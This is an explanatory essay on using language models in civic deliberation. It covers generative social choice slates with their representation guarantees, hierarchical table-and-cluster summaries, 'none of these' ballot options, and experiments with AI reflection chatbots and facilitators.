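With 100 residents and five statements, each statement is assigned to 20 residents, and a group needs at least 20 members to have a valid complaint. Suppose that 60 residents want a limit of 20 miles an hour, 20 want to keep the present limit, and 20 want speed bumps instead. Four of the statements are versions of the first view, and the fifth supports keeping the present limit. The 60 account for only three of the four versions, so the fourth has to be assigned to people with other views. If it is assigned to the 20 who want speed bumps, they might all rate it 1 out of 6, when they would all give a 6 to a statement calling for speed bumps. They would then have a valid complaint, and replacing the fourth version with a statement calling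 for speed bumps would resolve it.

The guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because it protects only groups of at least 20 people, and only when every member is badly served. If one member of a group of 20 has a statement she rates 6, the guarantee doesn't protect the other 19.

To build the slate, the model looks for a statement that 20 people would rate highly, by trying to maximise its 20th-highest rating. The software then matches this statement with the 20 people who like it most, sets those people aside, and repeats the search among the remaining 80, then 60, 40 and 20.

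Suppose 20 people would all rate some statement at least 5. Until one of them gets a match, all 20 are still available, so the model could choose that statement. It will choose a different one only if at least 20 people would also rate that one at least 5. The first of the group to get a match is therefore among 20 people who all rate their statement at least 5, so the group has no complaint.

This proof assumes that the model can predict exactly how each person would rate any statement and can find the best of all possible statements. Real models can do neither. Fish and colleagues used GPT-4o, which had trouble even identifying people who might agree with one another, so they used a separate clustering method for that step.

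The researchers tried the system on abortion policy. A first sample of 100 Americans answered questions in writing, taking a median of 26 minutes, and the system produced five statements from their answers. Three supported abortion rights and one opposed them. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but favored legal access in cases of special hardship. A second sample of 100 then rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 people to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible. In this second sample, 84 people said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented.

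That result is impressive, but a simpler method came close. When GPT-4o wrote five statements in response to a single request, 78 people gave one of the top two ratings and three felt less than well represented. The people who wrote the original answers never saw either slate.

For important decisions, Fish and colleagues propose a check called "trust, but verify". Participants would vote on one another's statements as well as the machine's slate, and would adopt the slate only if none of their own statements gave a group of 20 a valid complaint. Participants could therefore block the machine's slate with a statement of their own. But rating 105 statements at 15 seconds each would add 26 minutes.

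A 2025 successor with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice*, works out what remains of the guarantee when the model makes mistakes. Suppose its predictions are off by at most β points, the statements it writes fall short by at most δ points, and it finds only a share γ of the supporters it could have found. A group then has a complaint only if it is 1/γ times as large as before and its members rate their own statements more than 2β + δ points below t. If β and δ are both 1 and γ is 0.8, the group needs 25 members instead of 20, and members who rate their statements 3 can't complain even if they could all have had one they rate 6, which isn't much protection on a scale from 0 to 6. The formula also depends on the largest error, which can be far greater than the average.

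The successor also limits the slate's total length instead of fixing the number of statements, so a larger group gets more words. On comments by 41 people from an earlier consultation in Bowling Green, the successor did better than a single request to the model. About 5 per cent of the alternative statements tested against its slate revealed a valid complaint, compared with 13 per cent for the single request. But a language model, not the residents, supplied the ratings in this test.

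A slate of statements can show officials what the main groups think, and there is less reason to use bland wording when no single statement has to suit everyone. But a slate can't settle a question like what the speed limit should be, because a town has to choose a single limit.

### Tables and clusters

Hierarchical aggregation aims for a single statement but makes it easier to inspect. For 1,000 residents, Tessler and colleagues propose 100 tables grouped into ten clusters. The machine writes one statement for each table, one for each cluster and one for everybody, 111 in total. A resident can trace her table's view by reading the three that cover her, and if a condition she cares about disappears, she can see at which level it was dropped.

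A participant might spend 15 minutes at her table and two minutes reading and voting at each of the two higher levels, or 19 minutes in all. For 1,000 people, that is about 317 person-hours.

Small groups can hide a scattered minority, however. If the 30 residents who object to closing the bus route sit at random, about 23 of them will each be the only objector at their table, and only about three tables will have more than one. The first statement may leave out a lone objector's point. A minority can also outvote a majority when decisions pass through several levels. If six people decide for each table, six tables for each cluster and six clusters for the town, then 216 people sitting in the right places could outvote the other 784. Random seating makes this very unlikely, and a final vote by all 1,000 would catch it.

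This is still a proposal. Tessler and colleagues cite an earlier project that summarised whole books section by section, because its model could read only about 1,500 words at a time. But participants can object to a summary of their views, and the researchers say that the method needs testing with people.

### A vote for none of the drafts

A "none of these" option on the ballot takes participants almost no extra time, and it can change what a result means. Suppose 120 of 200 residents prefer the revised statement to the original, but 110 would rather have neither. A ballot without that option would show 60 per cent support for the revised statement, even though most residents would reject it.

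The ballot must also state what happens if "none of these" wins. The organisers could publish the opinions without a group statement, or ask for new drafts. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* would let 20 per cent of active participants force a reconsideration. In the speed-limit group that would be 40 people, so the 50 opponents could do it. If each resident spent five minutes on a new draft, the reconsideration would take the group about 17 person-hours. That seems reasonable once, but a determined minority could wear everyone else down by forcing it repeatedly, so the rules should limit how often it can happen. Refusing a draft also doesn't put a better one on the ballot, which is a reason to let objectors submit a rival text.

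People are also unlikely to refuse a draft that avoids every difficult choice. When Anthis and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated discussions about rules for groups of AI agents, the simulated participants were so easily satisfied that every discussion ended as early as it could. The researchers then had the participants divide a fixed budget among four priorities, which made disagreements visible. Real people may be harder to please, but a town could do something similar by listing the cost of a new speed limit beside its benefits on the ballot.

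### Preparing people to argue

AI can also help people deliberate without drafting anything. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that asked people about their views before they met. The 1,173 American participants were split into 391 groups of three, and each group discussed one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring people on Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) to work, or letting police use live facial recognition in public.

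Before a live text discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with the chatbot. It asked what they thought, what they knew and what they were assuming, and how an opponent might reason. It had instructions to stay neutral. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and a third group watched an unrelated video. Everyone then joined the discussion with two people who had prepared in the same way.

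The researchers scored the discussions with a version of the Discourse Quality Index, which gives credit for things including justifying a position, respecting counterarguments and looking for consensus. Groups that used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that watched the video, and 0.27 higher than those that reflected in writing. About 62 per cent of the chatbot groups scored higher than the median video group. Written reflection alone produced no detectable improvement and made people's positions slightly more extreme.

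The chatbot helped groups whose members disagreed, with a gain of 0.38 over the video, but made no clear difference in groups that started on the same side. This is encouraging, since disagreement is the reason for holding a deliberation. However, the same model ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so the scores may be biased towards the kind of reasoning the chatbot encouraged. The researchers checked the scores against a second model and against human judgments of 108 messages, and found good agreement.

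Participants who used the chatbot changed their minds earlier but not more. During the seven minutes, 30 per cent of them changed their position on a seven-point scale, compared with 17 per cent of those who watched the video. By the end of the discussion, the average change was about the same in every condition. Most of the chatbot's effects on attitudes, including a better understanding of opponents' reasons, had also shrunk or disappeared relative to the other conditions, perhaps because participants in those conditions had gained the same benefit from talking to real opponents.

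Other experiments have had AI help during the discussion itself. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups had to pool information to identify the best candidate. With an AI facilitator, 57 per cent succeeded, compared with 33 per cent without one. The charity groups in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* had no correct answer, and facilitation didn't significantly change how much they agreed. Both results fit the idea that AI can improve how people use reasons and information without necessarily bringing them closer together.

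If 1,000 residents each spent seven minutes with a chatbot, it would take 117 person-hours in total. Getting them to talk to one another afterwards is harder, because they have to be available at the same time. Li and colleagues recruited 1,465 paid participants, and a fifth never completed a discussion in a full group.
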